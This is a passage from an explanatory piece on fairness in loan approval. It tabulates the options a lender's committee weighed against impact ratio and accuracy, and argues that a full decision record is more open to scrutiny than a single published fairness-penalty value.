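| Review | After 12 months, or sooner if the ratio falls below 0.80, if 31 of the 40 borrowers default, or if the bank-account data cover two years |

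The options considered would fit on the same page.

| Option | Impact ratio | Correct decisions | Depends on group? | Committee's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0.75 | 75.0% | No | Rejected: too unequal |
| Approve 40 low scorers from B | 0.80 | 74.6% | Yes | Chosen |
| Approve one in six low scorers from either group | 0.80 | 74.0% | No | Rejected: loses 20 correct decisions instead of 8 |
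| Approve 200 low scorers from B | 1.00 | 73.0% | Yes | Rejected: about 120 of the new borrowers would default |
| Use the model built from bank-account records | 0.84 | 75.0% | No | Postponed: only eight months of data |

The record gives critics specific points to challenge. They could ask why the lender should use a rule of thumb for hiring to decide who gets a loan, or whether eight months of bank-account data might be enough. Low scorers in group A could argue that avoiding 12 further mistakes doesn't justify excluding them from the lottery. Critics could also check the review trigger. If the lender's 40% repayment estimate is right, there is only about a 2% chance of 31 or more defaults, so reaching 31 would be a good reason to doubt the estimate.

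Now suppose the lender publishes only this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Fairness penalty | λ = 0.3125 |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |

The lender's published value could be accurate, but the reader can't tell from it which formula the lender used, which groups it compared, or that it had postponed a fairer and equally accurate model. The same value produces 40 extra approvals in a formula that squares the approval gap and 200 in one that doesn't.
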